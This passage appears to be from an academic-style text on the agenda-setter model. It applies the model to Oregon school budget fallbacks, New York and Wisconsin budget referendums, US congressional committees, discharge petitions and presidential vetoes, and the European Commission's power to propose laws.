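School budget votes let researchers test the setter model with real money and thousands of voters. To measure the setter's advantage, they need districts whose fallback budgets differ for reasons unrelated to how much residents currently want to spend. Oregon had such districts because many fallback budgets there depended on what schools had spent in 1916.

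### Oregon's fallback budgets

Each year, an Oregon district could levy a certain amount without asking the voters. If it wanted more, it needed a majority. In the simplified formula that Romer and Rosenthal give, this amount was

base × 1.06ᵗ⁻¹⁹¹⁶,

where *t* is the year and the base depends on the district's spending in 1916. By 1971, the amount had grown to almost 25 times the base. A district with a large base could cover much of its budget this way, but many had a base of zero and had to win a vote every year to open their schools. As late as 1989, 100 of the state's 303 districts still had no base and had to ask voters for a levy every year, according to Mathis (1989), in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week*, although by then a refusal no longer left them without a budget.

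Some fallbacks were set after 1916, because voters could approve a new base. The base for the high schools of Barlow and Gresham, for example, dated from 1955. A base that voters approved later may partly reflect what they wanted to spend, which slightly weakens the test.

According to the median voter theory, two districts with similar families and tax burdens should spend the same amount, whatever their bases. The 1978 model instead predicts that the district with the worse fallback will spend more, as long as both fallbacks are below what the median voter wants. Voters did sometimes refuse to fund schools in Oregon, and schools closed nine times between 1976 and 1987 as a result, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*.

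Other districts had a high fallback. Portland's was so high that its board usually held no vote. According to a summary of the Oregon research in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, 1987), districts that held no vote spent, as a group, over 99 percent of their fallback. This is what the model predicts for officials who want as much as they can get. Officials who wanted to match the median voter's preferred budget would sometimes have spent less than the law allowed.

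### Spending under the threat of closure

Ladha and colleagues studied 111 districts that held votes on their budgets for the 1971–72 school year. Officials' first proposals averaged $957 per student, of which the state paid $229. The average fallback from local sources was $258.

They estimated an equation for the proposed budget per student, *E*, leaving out any state aid that voters overlooked:

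ln *E* = constant + 0.76 ln(income) − 0.37 ln(tax price) − 0.24 ln(students per family) + 0.13*H* + 0.19 ln *Z*.

The tax price is what a typical homeowner pays for each extra dollar of spending per student. The last two terms measure the effect of the fallback. *H* is 1 if the fallback is too low to keep the schools open and 0 otherwise. *Z* rises with the fallback above that threshold and is constant below it. Ladha and colleagues estimated the threshold from the data instead of choosing it in advance, and got $211 per student.

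Districts just below the threshold proposed 14.3 percent more than districts just above it. For a district with average local spending, that is about $100 per student. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4 to 25 percent, so there is fairly clear evidence of an effect, but its size is uncertain.

Above the threshold, a 10 percent higher fallback was associated with about 1.8 percent higher proposed spending. The simple model predicts the opposite when the fallback is below the median voter's ideal. By this estimate, a district with a fallback of about $430 would propose as much as one facing closure. Ladha and colleagues point out that the prediction becomes ambiguous when officials don't know who will turn out to vote. Even so, it is the jump in proposed spending at the point of closure that supports the setter model here, since spending did not fall steadily as fallbacks rose.

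Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, analysed Oregon districts that held referendums between 1981 and 1986. They concluded that large districts used low fallback budgets and implied threats of closure to get higher spending than the median voter wanted.

### State aid that voters overlooked

Ladha and colleagues also used the equation to estimate that voters failed to notice 97.5 percent of the state's aid, which is statistically indistinguishable from all of it. Each extra dollar of aid therefore raised school spending by about a dollar and did not reduce local taxes. Voters approved a local budget as if there were no aid, and officials spent the aid in addition to that budget. This increased spending in the average district by about 31 percent.

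Voters who overlooked the aid also overestimated the harm of rejecting a budget. Suppose that if voters reject the budget, a district still has $150 per student in local funds and $229 in aid. The total of $379 is enough to keep the schools open. But voters who don't know about the aid think the district would have only $150, less than the $211 needed to keep the schools open, and vote as if they would close.

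This finding is less secure than the one about closure. Ladha and colleagues inferred what voters knew from district spending, without asking any voters. Stevens and Mason found nearly the reverse in large Oregon districts, which used state aid in the 1980s to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar. In New York, Romer and colleagues generally found that aid did not have an unusually strong effect on spending, although they had technical difficulties with some of the calculations.

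### The safety net of 1987

The 1971 study compares different districts in the same year, so an unmeasured difference between them could explain the results. For example, a suburb that was farmland in 1916 might have both a tiny base and many young families who care about schools. The equation adjusts for the number of students per family but not for how much parents value education.

*Is the Median Voter Decisive?* notes that earlier tests of who decides local spending relied on comparisons of this kind. It instead compares votes on two California proposals to make school bonds easier to pass, one lowering the required majority from 67 to 50 percent and the other from 67 to 55. The results suggest that under majority rule the decisive voter has a below-median income. If that was also true in Oregon, the family with the median income was not the one officials had to satisfy. Ladha and colleagues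 had warned against reading their equation that way.

A change in the law allows a better test because it alters the fallback while much else about a district stays the same. Oregon voters rejected such a change in 1977 by 69 to 31 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 1, Elections for School District Levies Amendment (May 1977)*. The proposal would have limited districts to two levy votes a year unless voters petitioned for more, and after two defeats the board could have set a levy close to the previous year's. The 1978 model implies that this fallback would have protected many voters from inflated budgets.

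In May 1987, Oregon voters approved a "safety net". Until then, the fallback had often been zero or close to it. From 1987 through 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran and colleagues compared the two periods and found that officials lost much of their ability to win large budgets by threatening something worse. This is stronger evidence than the 1971 comparison because a statewide vote changed the fallback.

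The simplified town shows why the safety net might stop budgets from growing without reversing earlier increases. With a fallback of $90 million, the board gets $110 million. If that $110 million becomes the next fallback, all three voters refuse any further increase, because their ideal points of $97 million, $100 million and $104 million are already below it. They can't lower spending either, since only the board can propose a cut.

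Many districts could not win an increase. By late September 1987, 37 of Oregon's 304 districts, with 15 percent of its public school students, were running on the safety net. By May 1989, Mathis reported, the number had reached 48. Hillsboro voters could refuse $2.5 million without closing the schools, though the district then cut 50 teachers and stopped funding sports. The safety net was probably not the only reason for such defeats, because Oregon's economy had been sluggish and resistance to higher school budgets was already widespread.

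The new fallback also got worse with time because it was fixed in dollars. If costs rise by 4 percent a year, a budget frozen for three years buys 11 percent less. In Josephine County, the district laid off 65 employees and temporarily stopped all school buses when revenue was $800,000 lower than two years earlier. Under the model, officials would slowly regain some bargaining power as the frozen budget became less attractive.

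The experiment ended before anyone could observe this for long. In 1989, voters rejected a plan to give districts up-to-date tax bases; the vote was 59 to 41 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)*. In 1990, they passed Measure 5, which capped local property taxes and changed how the state's schools were financed (Education Week, 2003).

Researchers who have no change in the law to study often compare places that narrowly approved a tax with places that narrowly rejected it. This method assumes that chance decided which side of 50 percent each place fell on. Conlin and Thompson (2023), in *Agenda-Setting and Tax Referenda*, tested this assumption on tax votes in school districts, counties and other local governments. The places that narrowly approved a tax differed from those that narrowly rejected it in ways the authorities could control, such as the referendum's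 structure and timing, but not in characteristics over which the authorities had less control. The number of close results also changed at the 50 percent line. Conlin and Thompson conclude that the method is doubtful when an authority can set the agenda, unless it uses only extremely close elections. A proposer's control of timing therefore makes the agenda setter's advantage harder to measure.

### Large and small districts in New York

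The Oregon studies assume that officials want the largest budget they can get. An elected board might instead try to give the median voter what they want, and the size of the yes vote is some evidence of which it is doing. A board that asks for as much as will pass should win about half the vote, while one that proposes the median voter's favourite budget should usually win by more.

Romer and colleagues looked at 544 New York districts in the 1975–76 school year. Officials lost the first vote in 142 of them.

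| Students in the district | Number of districts | Average yes vote, first attempt | Defeated at first attempt | Average yes vote, second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3,000 | 362 | 63.9% | 21% | 51.4% |
| 3,000 to 6,000 | 111 | 55.0% | 31% | 50.8% |
| Over 6,000 | 71 | 49.9% | 46% | 48.1% |

Only large districts look like the budget maximisers of the 1978 model. Romer and colleagues also estimated that, after adjusting for income and tax price, a district with 10,000 students would spend 9.6 percent more per student than one with 1,000.

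But a close vote can also mean that residents disagree widely about spending. Suppose the fallback is $98 million and a board proposes the median voter's ideal budget, $100 million. Everyone whose ideal budget is above $99 million votes yes. If ideal budgets are spread evenly from $97 million to $103 million, that is two-thirds of the voters. If they are spread evenly from $80 million to $120 million, it is only 52.5 percent, although the proposal is the same. Large districts probably contain a wider range of opinion, and Romer and colleagues concluded that this was the main reason votes there were closer.

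The second votes are harder to explain if boards serve the median voter. The average yes vote at the second attempt was close to 50 percent in districts of every size, but a board that had misjudged what residents wanted could have used the first result to write a budget with wide support. Romer and colleagues suggest that the districts that lost the first vote tended to be the ones where officials had chosen to "play 'hardball'".

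Officials clearly lost votes when they proposed larger budgets. In the basic version of the model, a budget 11 percent above what a typical district with the same income and tax price would spend lowered the expected yes vote from 53.4 percent to 49.8 percent. This gives a rough idea of how far above typical spending officials could go before they risked defeat.

New York's referendums can't show the effect of a very bad fallback, because schools there can stay open on a contingency budget. Districts on a contingency budget did not spend noticeably less than similar districts where voters approved the proposed budget. The model can explain this, because a fallback slightly above the median voter's ideal and one slightly below it lead to similar spending. Romer and colleagues couldn't check this explanation, because they couldn't tell what the fallback would have been in districts that passed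 their budgets.

They estimated that if a budget needed 60 percent of the vote instead of a simple majority, average spending would fall by about 5 percent, and spending in the most affected district would fall by 17 percent. With a two-thirds requirement, average spending would fall by about 9 percent. These figures assume that officials would aim for the same margin over the new requirement as they had over the old one. The change would make little difference in small districts where budgets already passed easily.

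### Asking again

An Oregon school district that lost a budget vote in 1971 could try again, holding up to six votes for one year's budget. All 111 districts that Ladha and colleagues studied eventually passed a budget: 69 at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth.

Officials conceded very little between votes. They resubmitted 16 of the 42 defeated budgets unchanged and increased three slightly. They cut the other 23, but only 10 by more than 2 percent. The average proposal fell from $985 per student at the first vote to $973 at the second. In 2026, Goshen's board likewise won its second vote with a budget of almost the same size.

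Ladha and colleagues expected officials to learn from the result, cutting the budget more after a heavy defeat than after a narrow one. They measured this on a scale from 0, where officials ignore the result, to 1, where they correct their whole mistake. The estimate was 0.22, with a standard error of the same size, so the data showed no clear learning. Since only 42 districts held a second vote and 17 a third, the study could easily have missed moderate learning.

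Officials may also have had good reason not to cut their budgets. Ladha and colleagues cite Daniel Rubinfeld's study of a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget and then passed an identical one. Turnout was higher in the second vote, especially among women with school-age children. In some Oregon districts, the number of no votes fell even though many more people voted, which suggests some residents changed their minds as closure came nearer.

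New York's results also varied from one vote to the next. Among districts that voted twice, the correlation between the first and second yes votes was only 0.21, though it would probably be higher if districts that won easily had also voted again. When results vary this much, another attempt helps even an official who has learned nothing from the last one. If each vote had an independent, even chance of passing, an official with three attempts would succeed seven times in eight.

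In Wisconsin, districts need voters' approval to exceed a state limit on their revenue or to borrow for buildings. The Wisconsin Policy Forum's *Voters Approve Majority of Referenda Even as “Retry” Efforts Increase* (2025) counts 1,081 requests since 1990 that failed at the first attempt. It defines a retry as another request for the same general purpose within two years.

| Purpose | Failed requests that districts retried | Eventually passed |
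|---|---|---|
| Buildings and other capital projects | 350 | 284 (81%) |
| Running costs | 284 | 200 (70%) |

In total, 484 of the 1,081 refusals, or 45 percent, were eventually followed by some form of approval. Districts often asked for less the next time, and the Forum counts a building request as successful if the district split it into parts and at least one passed, so voters didn't necessarily accept what they had first rejected. Districts may also be more likely to retry when they expect to win. Even a large concession can fail, as when Arrowhead Union High School cut its request from $261.2 million to $136.2 million and lost again.

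Retries have become more common. Districts retried fewer than half of the requests for running costs that first failed between 2011 and 2013, but more than 80 percent of those that first failed between 2022 and 2024. In February and April 2025, 36 of the 94 questions on Wisconsin's ballots were retries, and 17 of them passed. One of the 17 was in Mauston, where voters approved money for running costs on the third attempt, after the district told them it would otherwise have to dissolve.

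A 2018 Wisconsin law may have encouraged this. If voters reject a district's request for running costs, the district can't benefit from increases in the state's minimum revenue limit for three years unless it wins a later vote, so officials have another reason to ask again. The law also makes the fallback worse for districts near that minimum, which, in the 1978 model, helps officials win approval for larger budgets.

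## The US Congress: committees that control bills and presidents who can veto them

Oregon's school officials wrote the budgets, and voters could only accept or reject them. In Congress, a committee can hold a bill back, but the full House or Senate (the floor) can usually amend it, and the president can veto it. Congress is therefore useful for studying how much of its advantage a setter keeps when others can rewrite its proposals or go around it.

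### Committees that keep the gate closed

The House sends each new bill to a committee, and its chair can kill the bill by never bringing it up for a vote, as The Spokesman-Review explains. Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay analysed this power in 1983. In the basic case, a committee decides whether to release a bill, but the full chamber can freely amend any bill it releases.

Suppose the possible policies run from 0 to 100. The committee's ideal point is 70, and the median member of the House is at 40. Any bill that reaches the floor ends up at 40, because a majority will vote for amendments that move it there. That is 30 points from the committee's ideal, so the committee releases a bill only if the status quo is further away than that. It blocks every bill when the status quo is between 40 and 100. If the status quo is 90, the committee and the median member both prefer 70 to 90, but the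 committee still blocks the bill because members would amend it to 40.

The outcome depends on what other powers the committee has:

| Status quo | Committee can only block a bill at the start | Committee can also veto the amended bill | Floor can't amend the committee's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 90 | 90 | 50 | 70 |

With gatekeeping alone, the committee can preserve the status quo but can't move policy past 40 towards its own ideal. To do that, it needs the protection from amendments that the setter has in the 1978 model. House committees sometimes get this protection from a closed rule. Dahm and Glazer cite a 2010 estimate that the House used one for half of its controversial floor business.

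When the status quo is 90, a final veto allows a compromise that gatekeeping prevents, because the committee can reject anything below 50, as in the earlier example of the superintendent and the school board. Crombez and colleagues therefore ask why a legislature would ever create a gatekeeping right, and they found few written ones. Committees do block bills, but the chamber has usually kept some way to overrule them.

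### A second chance in conference

The floor can overrule committees, yet it often accepts what they do. The traditional explanation is that members defer to each other's committees and expect the same in return. Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, doubted that such an informal bargain could last, because members would often gain by breaking it. They argued that committees are powerful because they get a second chance at a bill after the floor has amended it.

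The House and Senate must pass a bill in the same form before it can go to the president. If their versions differ, each can send negotiators to a conference committee. A majority of each delegation must sign the compromise, which then returns to both chambers for a vote without amendments. Most negotiators come from the committees that handled the bill. Shepsle and Weingast counted the members of conferences from 1981 to 1983, leaving out some very large spending and budget bills, and found that only 14 of about 2,570 came from outside the responsible committees.

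A committee that expects to control the conference can affect earlier votes on the floor. In Shepsle and Weingast's example, a legislature has three members, and the third acts as the committee. The committee proposes a bill that it and the second member both prefer to the status quo. The first member then offers an amendment that the first two members prefer to the bill but the committee likes less than the status quo. If the second member supports the amendment, the committee will kill the bill in conference. To avoid being left with the status quo, the second member votes against the amendment, even though they prefer it to the bill.

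This vote would look like deference to the committee's expertise. But the theory also predicts that members won't defer when an amendment makes a bill worse for the committee but still better than the status quo. The committee then has no reason to kill the bill, so its threat to do so isn't credible and the amendment passes.

The conference can also make the committee an agenda setter, because the chambers can't amend the compromise. In the earlier example with a status quo of 90, the floor would pass a bill at 50. If the committee's negotiators could bring back 70 instead, the floor would accept it, because the median member prefers 70 to 90. In practice, the other chamber's negotiators also have to agree, and both chambers have to prefer the result to the status quo.

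Shepsle and Weingast's theory implies that a change in a committee's membership can shift policy even if the rest of Congress stays the same. They cite research by Weingast and Moran on the Federal Trade Commission, whose policy changed direction in the 1970s after the membership of its Senate oversight committee changed. That fits the theory, although one agency's history isn't enough to rule out other causes.

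Keith Krehbiel disputed the whole argument in *Why Are Congressional Committees Powerful?* (Krehbiel, Shepsle and Weingast 1987), an exchange between the three. He argued that committees had never held a final veto that their chambers couldn't get around. For example, the two chambers can avoid a conference by sending amendments back and forth until one accepts the other's version. Shepsle and Weingast noted that as many as three-quarters of public laws never went to conference, but replied that nearly all major bills did. Their reply is weaker now, because Congress seldom holds conferences and party leaders negotiate many of the final texts.

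### Discharge petitions

A House majority can also take a bill away from a committee before the committee reports it. If the committee has held the bill for at least 30 days, members can sign a *discharge petition*, which needs 218 signatures, a majority of the full House. Seven legislative days after the petition reaches that number, any signer can move to bring the bill to the floor.

For most of the rule's history, petitions seldom succeeded. Wolfensberger, writing in The Hill, cites a count of 563 petitions filed between 1931 and 2002. The House adopted 26 and considered another 42 by other means. Shepsle and Weingast thought members rarely used petitions because a committee that lost control of a bill at the start could still kill it in conference.

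A discharge petition resembles the right of initiative discussed earlier, so its effect depends on how hard it is to use. Petitions take time and organisation, and members of the majority party who support one also anger their own leaders. Suppose that, for the median member at 40, these drawbacks are as bad as moving policy 15 points further away. The committee can then safely block a bill when the status quo is 50, which is 10 points from the median, but not when it is 60, which is 20 points away.

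The 2025 petition on the Justice Department's files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein shows both sides of this calculation. Thomas Massie, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, led it. According to The Denver Gazette (2025), the House Oversight Committee released 33,000 files hours after the petition opened. The release made signing seem less necessary, and the White House made signing riskier by warning Republicans that it would regard support for Massie as "a very hostile act". The petition nevertheless reached 218 signatures in November 2025. The House then passed the bill 427 to 1, and it became law.

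Massie led a second petition in 2026, for a bill that would let Epstein's survivors, state attorneys general and members of Congress sue over withheld records. All the House Democrats signed the petition, but only four Republicans did (Lozano, *Epstein Files Bill Gets 218 Signatures, Clearing Path to House Vote*, 2026). Yet the House passed the bill 419 to 4 on 1 December (ABC News, *House overwhelmingly passes 2nd Epstein files transparency bill*, 2026).

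Nearly all the Republicans who voted for the bill had therefore chosen not to sign the petition. Some may have trusted their leaders to schedule a vote anyway, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said before the vote that he was not urging members to oppose the bill. Others may have preferred to avoid the subject but been unwilling to vote publicly against a popular bill. Either way, a bill can have enough support to pass but never reach the floor because too few members will help to force a vote.

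By May 2026, eight discharge petitions had reached 218 signatures in the current Congress, more than in any earlier Congress since the modern rule began, according to Axios' *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker* (2026). At least two more have done so since, including the second Epstein petition. Washington Examiner's *How the 'discharge petition' is frustrating House leadership* (2026) reports that a handful of Republicans joined united Democrats in each of the first eight cases.

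Narrow majorities make such coalitions easier to form, according to Axios' *Congress rebuilds this rare "Hail Mary" tactic into a major new weapon* (2025). A united minority of 213 needs five members of the majority party to sign, while a minority of 190 needs 28. Democrat Donald Norcross's petition for a bill to speed up union negotiations got 211 Democratic and seven Republican signatures in just a month.

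Leaders can respond to a petition with a proposal of their own. In May 2026, Democrats began a discharge petition for the Major Richard Star Act, which would let more combat-injured veterans collect full retirement pay as well as disability benefits, at a cost of about $11 billion. Weeks later, in an example of the bundling discussed earlier, Republicans combined that measure with others in a larger bill that would pay for the benefits by cutting payments for tinnitus and sleep apnea. The larger bill stalled, and the petition reached 218 signatures in September, according to Roll Call's *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition* (2026).

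Leaders can also bargain with the petition's sponsor. In 2025, Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, gathered enough signatures to force a vote on letting House members who are new parents vote by proxy. The Washington Times (2025) reported that she dropped the petition in return for a weaker arrangement that records absent parents' positions on bills. A petition can therefore win a concession without a vote on the original proposal. Jackman (2016), in *Letting Majorities Rule*, suggested that the threat of a petition alone might break the deadlock over an immigration bill that the Senate had passed and House leaders opposed. The House never voted on that bill, so the threat doesn't always work.

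Getting a bill to the House floor is also only part of making it law. By May 2026, the first Epstein act was the only law to come from the eight successful petitions. Several other bills had passed the House, but the Senate, which controls its own agenda, hadn't taken them up. In 1987, Shepsle and Weingast attributed the failure of discharged bills to the committee's second chance in conference, but these bills never reached conference.

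### Do committee members get more money?

If control over proposals is valuable, the legislators who have it should get more money for their districts. *Estimating the Value of Proposal Power* (Knight, 2005) tests this on the transportation projects that Congress funded in 1991 and 1998. Members of the House committee that wrote the transportation bills secured more project spending for their districts than other members did, as bargaining models predict. The evidence was more mixed on whether their advantage was as large as the models imply.

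Dahm and Glazer list similar findings for party leaders and members of the appropriations committees, which write the annual spending bills. In one study, earmarks (funds set aside for a particular project) for Harry Reid, then the Senate majority leader, exceeded the Senate average by more than one standard deviation. One leader's success could have many causes, but the pattern recurs across several studies.

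Comparing members with each other can mislead, because members seek committee seats that suit their districts. Suppose a district with a large port gets $20 million more than average every year, whoever represents it. If representatives of such districts tend to join the transportation committee, its members will appear to gain $20 million from their seats even if the seats bring in no extra money.

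Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler addressed this problem in *Cardinals or Clerics?* (2016) by comparing what a district received when its member held a committee seat with what it received when the same member didn't. They used decades of data on federal spending and committee assignments. In the port example, this comparison would correctly show no gain. Berry and Fowler found that seats on important committees brought little extra money. The exceptions were the chairs of the appropriations subcommittees, known in Congress as cardinals. Their districts received more, but only from programmes their own subcommittees controlled.

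This fits the setter model better than the idea that all committee members share the power to propose, because a subcommittee chair largely controls the draft while an ordinary member has one vote among many. It also suggests that simple comparisons overstate the value of a committee seat, though Knight's result may still hold for transportation projects, which a committee can assign to particular districts. Much federal money follows formulas that a committee member can't easily change for one district.

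A chair can also use control over projects to punish opponents. Senator James Buckley of New York once tried to remove 44 public works projects from a bill. The committee voted down all his amendments and instead cut projects in New York. Shepsle and Weingast think such punishment works best when bills come up regularly and contain separate items for many members. A committee that handles a specialised subject may have nothing to take away from a critic.

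### How often the majority party loses

Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue in *Setting the Agenda* (2005) that the majority party is the real gatekeeper in the House. It uses the Speaker, committee chairs and the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, to control most of what reaches the floor. Its leaders don't always get their bills passed, but they can usually prevent votes that would divide the party and leave most of its members on the losing side.

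Cox and McCubbins tested this by counting how often a party is *rolled*, meaning that a bill passes even though most of the party's members voted against it. Over more than a century, the majority party was rolled on only a few percent of final votes on bills, while the minority party was rolled far more often.

The difference is what one would expect if the majority party controls the agenda, but it could also arise because the party's median is close to the floor median. Suppose status quos are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the floor always moves policy to its median, 50. A member at 60 prefers any status quo between 50 and 70 to a policy of 50. If that member is the median of the majority party, the party will be rolled on about 20 percent of bills unless it can block them. If the party's median is 52, it will be rolled on only 4 percent, even with no control over the agenda.

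| Party's median member | Status quos on which most of the party opposes a move to 50 | Share of bills on which the party is rolled if nobody can block them |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 50 to 54 | 4% |
| 60 | 50 to 70 | 20% |
| 70 | 50 to 90 | 40% |

The rarity of majority rolls is therefore stronger evidence of agenda control when the parties are far apart, as they are in today's House, but it doesn't show whether leaders blocked unwelcome bills or persuaded their members to vote for them. Roll rates can also miss a failure of agenda control. The second Epstein bill reached the floor through a petition that almost no Republicans signed, but most Republicans then voted for the bill, so their party was not rolled.

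### The veto and spending

The president can't introduce a bill. An ally in Congress can introduce one for the president, but Congress doesn't have to vote on it. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill that Congress passes. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned and prevented its return. In that case the bill dies, which is called a *pocket veto*.

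In *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions* (1988), Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins asked whether the veto lets presidents change how much Congress spends. They compared what presidents requested for individual agencies with what Congress appropriated over several postwar decades. The veto restrained spending when a president wanted to spend less than Congress did, but it didn't help a president who wanted to spend more.

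They explained this difference by the status quo. If Congress and the president can't agree on an agency's annual budget, Congress usually passes a *continuing resolution*, a temporary law that continues funding at about the existing level. Suppose the resolution would give an agency $100 million, and Congress wants $120 million. A president who wants $105 million will accept at most $110 million, so Congress has to settle for that. A president who wants $130 million prefers $120 million to $100 million. Congress knows this president will sign, so it can offer exactly what it wants.

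The same model shows that the result isn't a general rule about vetoes:

| Fallback ($ million) | Congress wants | President wants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 105 | 110 |
| 100 | 120 | 130 | 120 |
| 0 | 120 | 105 | 120 |
| 115 | 100 | 130 | 115 |

If a veto would close the agency, even the president who wants less spending accepts $120 million. Oregon's school officials could use the same threat before 1987. But if spending after a veto would be higher than Congress wants, a president who opposes cuts can use the veto to prevent them. For example, benefits such as Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, continue under existing law unless Congress changes it.

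Comparing requests with results can also make the veto look weaker than it is. A president who expects Congress to cut a request might ask for more than they want, which would widen the gap between request and result. Still, the difference that Kiewiet and McCubbins found is what the setter model predicts when the fallback is low but not disastrous.

### Threats and second attempts

Charles Cameron collected the record of vetoes and veto threats from 1945 to 1992 for *Veto Bargaining* (2000). Presidents vetoed only a small share of the bills they received, but most bills are minor. Vetoes and veto threats were both much more common for important bills when the president's opponents controlled Congress.

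After a veto threat, Congress usually changed the bill in the president's direction, and presidents who won concessions were less likely to veto the bill. When Congress revived a bill after a veto, it again tended to make concessions. These patterns fit the models described earlier, in which the setter learns about what the veto holder wants from a threat or a refusal. They don't fit the simplest setter model, in which Congress already knows what the president will accept and vetoes never happen.

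The effect of the threats themselves is hard to measure. Presidents may threaten mostly when they expect Congress to give way. Congress may also add provisions to a bill while planning to trade them away later. Removing them then looks like a gain for the president, although the final bill may be what Congress wanted all along. To isolate the effect of a threat, researchers would need to know what Congress would have passed if it had expected no threat.

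### Overriding a veto

A president's veto is weaker than the pure veto in the basic model because Congress can override it with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The setter doesn't need the president's consent if its bill can win those votes.

Suppose the president's ideal point is 50, Congress's is 90, and the status quo is 40. If Congress couldn't override a veto, the best it could get would be 60. Now suppose two-thirds of the members in each chamber have ideal points of 60 or higher. The member at 60, whose vote decides whether the override succeeds, will accept anything up to 80. Congress can therefore pass 80 over a veto. The president ends up 30 points from their ideal, compared with 10 under the status quo.

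In the basic model, a veto holder never does worse than the status quo, but a president can. The result is therefore a limit on presidents' bargaining power and doesn't guarantee them an outcome at least as good as the status quo. The veto still has some value here, because without it Congress would have passed 90.

Congress has overridden only about 7 percent of the vetoes in which the president returned the bill, partly because both sides count votes carefully beforehand. Dahm and Glazer note that Congress overrode the veto of the 2008 farm bill. Between 1995 and 2010, 24 congressional districts received more than half of the $167.3 billion paid in farm commodity subsidies. A bill can evidently win a two-thirds majority even when a few districts get most of one of its main benefits.

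President Donald Trump received the second Epstein bill on 4 December 2026 and had not indicated whether he would sign it, according to *What Trump Promised on Epstein Files on Campaign* (Backus, 2026). The Senate had passed it unanimously, so support in both chambers was far above two-thirds. With that much support, a veto threat gives a president little influence over a bill's contents.

A president may still be able to delay such a bill with a late veto. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in USA Today, explains that a veto would make it much harder for Congress to pass the bill again before its session ended. Bills expire at the end of a Congress, so the next Congress would have to start over. Massie argued that a veto would only postpone the law, because Democrats would pass the bill once they took control of the House and Senate. How much a late veto achieves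 therefore depends on who controls the agenda in the next Congress.

### Executive action

Unlike a player who can only veto, presidents can sometimes change the status quo without Congress. They can issue executive orders and direct federal agencies, within limits set by the law and the courts. Congress then needs a new law to reverse the change, and the president can veto that law. William Howell analysed this kind of power in *Power without Persuasion* (2003).

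Suppose again that the president is at 50, Congress is at 90, and the member who decides an override is at 60, but the status quo is now 20. The member at 60 will accept anything up to 100, so Congress can pass 90 over a veto. If the president first moves the status quo to 60 by executive order, that member no longer supports any increase, and Congress can't override a veto. The president ends up 10 points from their ideal instead of 40.

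The president wouldn't do as well by ordering their own ideal policy. If the order moved the status quo to 50, the member at 60 would accept anything up to 70, so Congress would pass 70 over a veto. The order has to satisfy just enough legislators to prevent an override. An order is also less secure than a law, because a later president can revoke it.

Congress sometimes gives the president the power to propose, which reverses their usual roles. Under *fast-track* procedures for trade agreements, the president negotiates an agreement that Congress can accept or reject but can't amend.

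The executive branch also has influence after a bill becomes law, because it carries out the law. The first Epstein act required the Justice Department to publish its files. In January 2026, the department said it was releasing about 3 million of roughly 6 million pages and withholding most of the rest, partly to protect victims. Members of both parties criticised the release, and Massie said the department was still withholding records it should have made public. The second bill would let people outside the department challenge those decisions in court.

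## The European Commission's monopoly on proposing laws

In the European Union, almost every law has to start as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, whereas any member of the US Congress can introduce a bill. The Council, where ministers from the national governments vote, must approve the proposal before it becomes law, and usually the directly elected European Parliament must too. The Commission is therefore in much the same position as the setter in the 1978 model, except that the other two institutions can amend what it writes.

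### The treaty rules

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, summarised the rules in *Council v Commission* (2015). With a few exceptions, Parliament and the Council can adopt a law only on the basis of a Commission proposal. On police cooperation, for example, a quarter of the member states can also propose a law. The Commission normally decides whether to make a proposal and what the proposal contains. Parliament and the Council can each ask for a proposal, but the Commission can refuse if it gives its reasons.

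Under the *ordinary legislative procedure*, which covers most EU laws, Parliament decides by majority and the Council by *qualified majority*. Since 2014, a qualified majority has normally meant 55 percent of the governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. But under Article 293 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council can amend a Commission proposal only unanimously, so a single government that prefers the Commission's version can stop the others from changing it. Without this rule, a qualified majority could rewrite any proposal as it wished.

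The Commission can change its own proposal at any time until the Council has acted. This lets the Commission decide how many votes a compromise needs. If most governments want a change and the Commission writes it into the proposal, a qualified majority is enough, because the Council is accepting a Commission text.

Article 293 lifts the unanimity requirement for the EU's budget and for *conciliation*, the last stage of the ordinary procedure, in which a joint committee tries to settle the remaining disagreements between Parliament and the Council.

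### Seven governments

*Institutional Games Rational Actors Play* (Rasmussen, 2000) analyses these rules with a Council of seven governments, each with one vote, where a qualified majority is five. Suppose their ideal points are 10, 20 and so on up to 70, on a scale of how strictly the EU should regulate some subject. There is no EU law on it yet, so the status quo is 0. The Commission wants 100, and everyone cares only about how far the outcome is from their ideal point.

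The Commission needs the votes of the governments at 30 to 70. The government at 30 will accept anything up to 60, so the Commission proposes 60. The governments at 10 and 20 would rather have no law, but five votes are enough without them. The governments at 10 to 50 would like to lower the figure, but those at 60 and 70 refuse, so the governments cannot unanimously agree on an amendment.

The result changes with the number of votes needed:

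| Votes needed to accept | Votes needed to amend | Most the Commission can get |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 60 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 5 | 4 | 40 |
| 7 | 7 | 20 |

The unanimity rule is thus worth 10 points to the Commission, compared with a rule that let five governments amend. The last row resembles the EU between 1966 and the mid-1980s. France had insisted on a right to veto laws that affected vital national interests, and the other governments accepted this, so the most reluctant government set the limit. Rasmussen puts the outcome lower still, at that government's own ideal point of 10.

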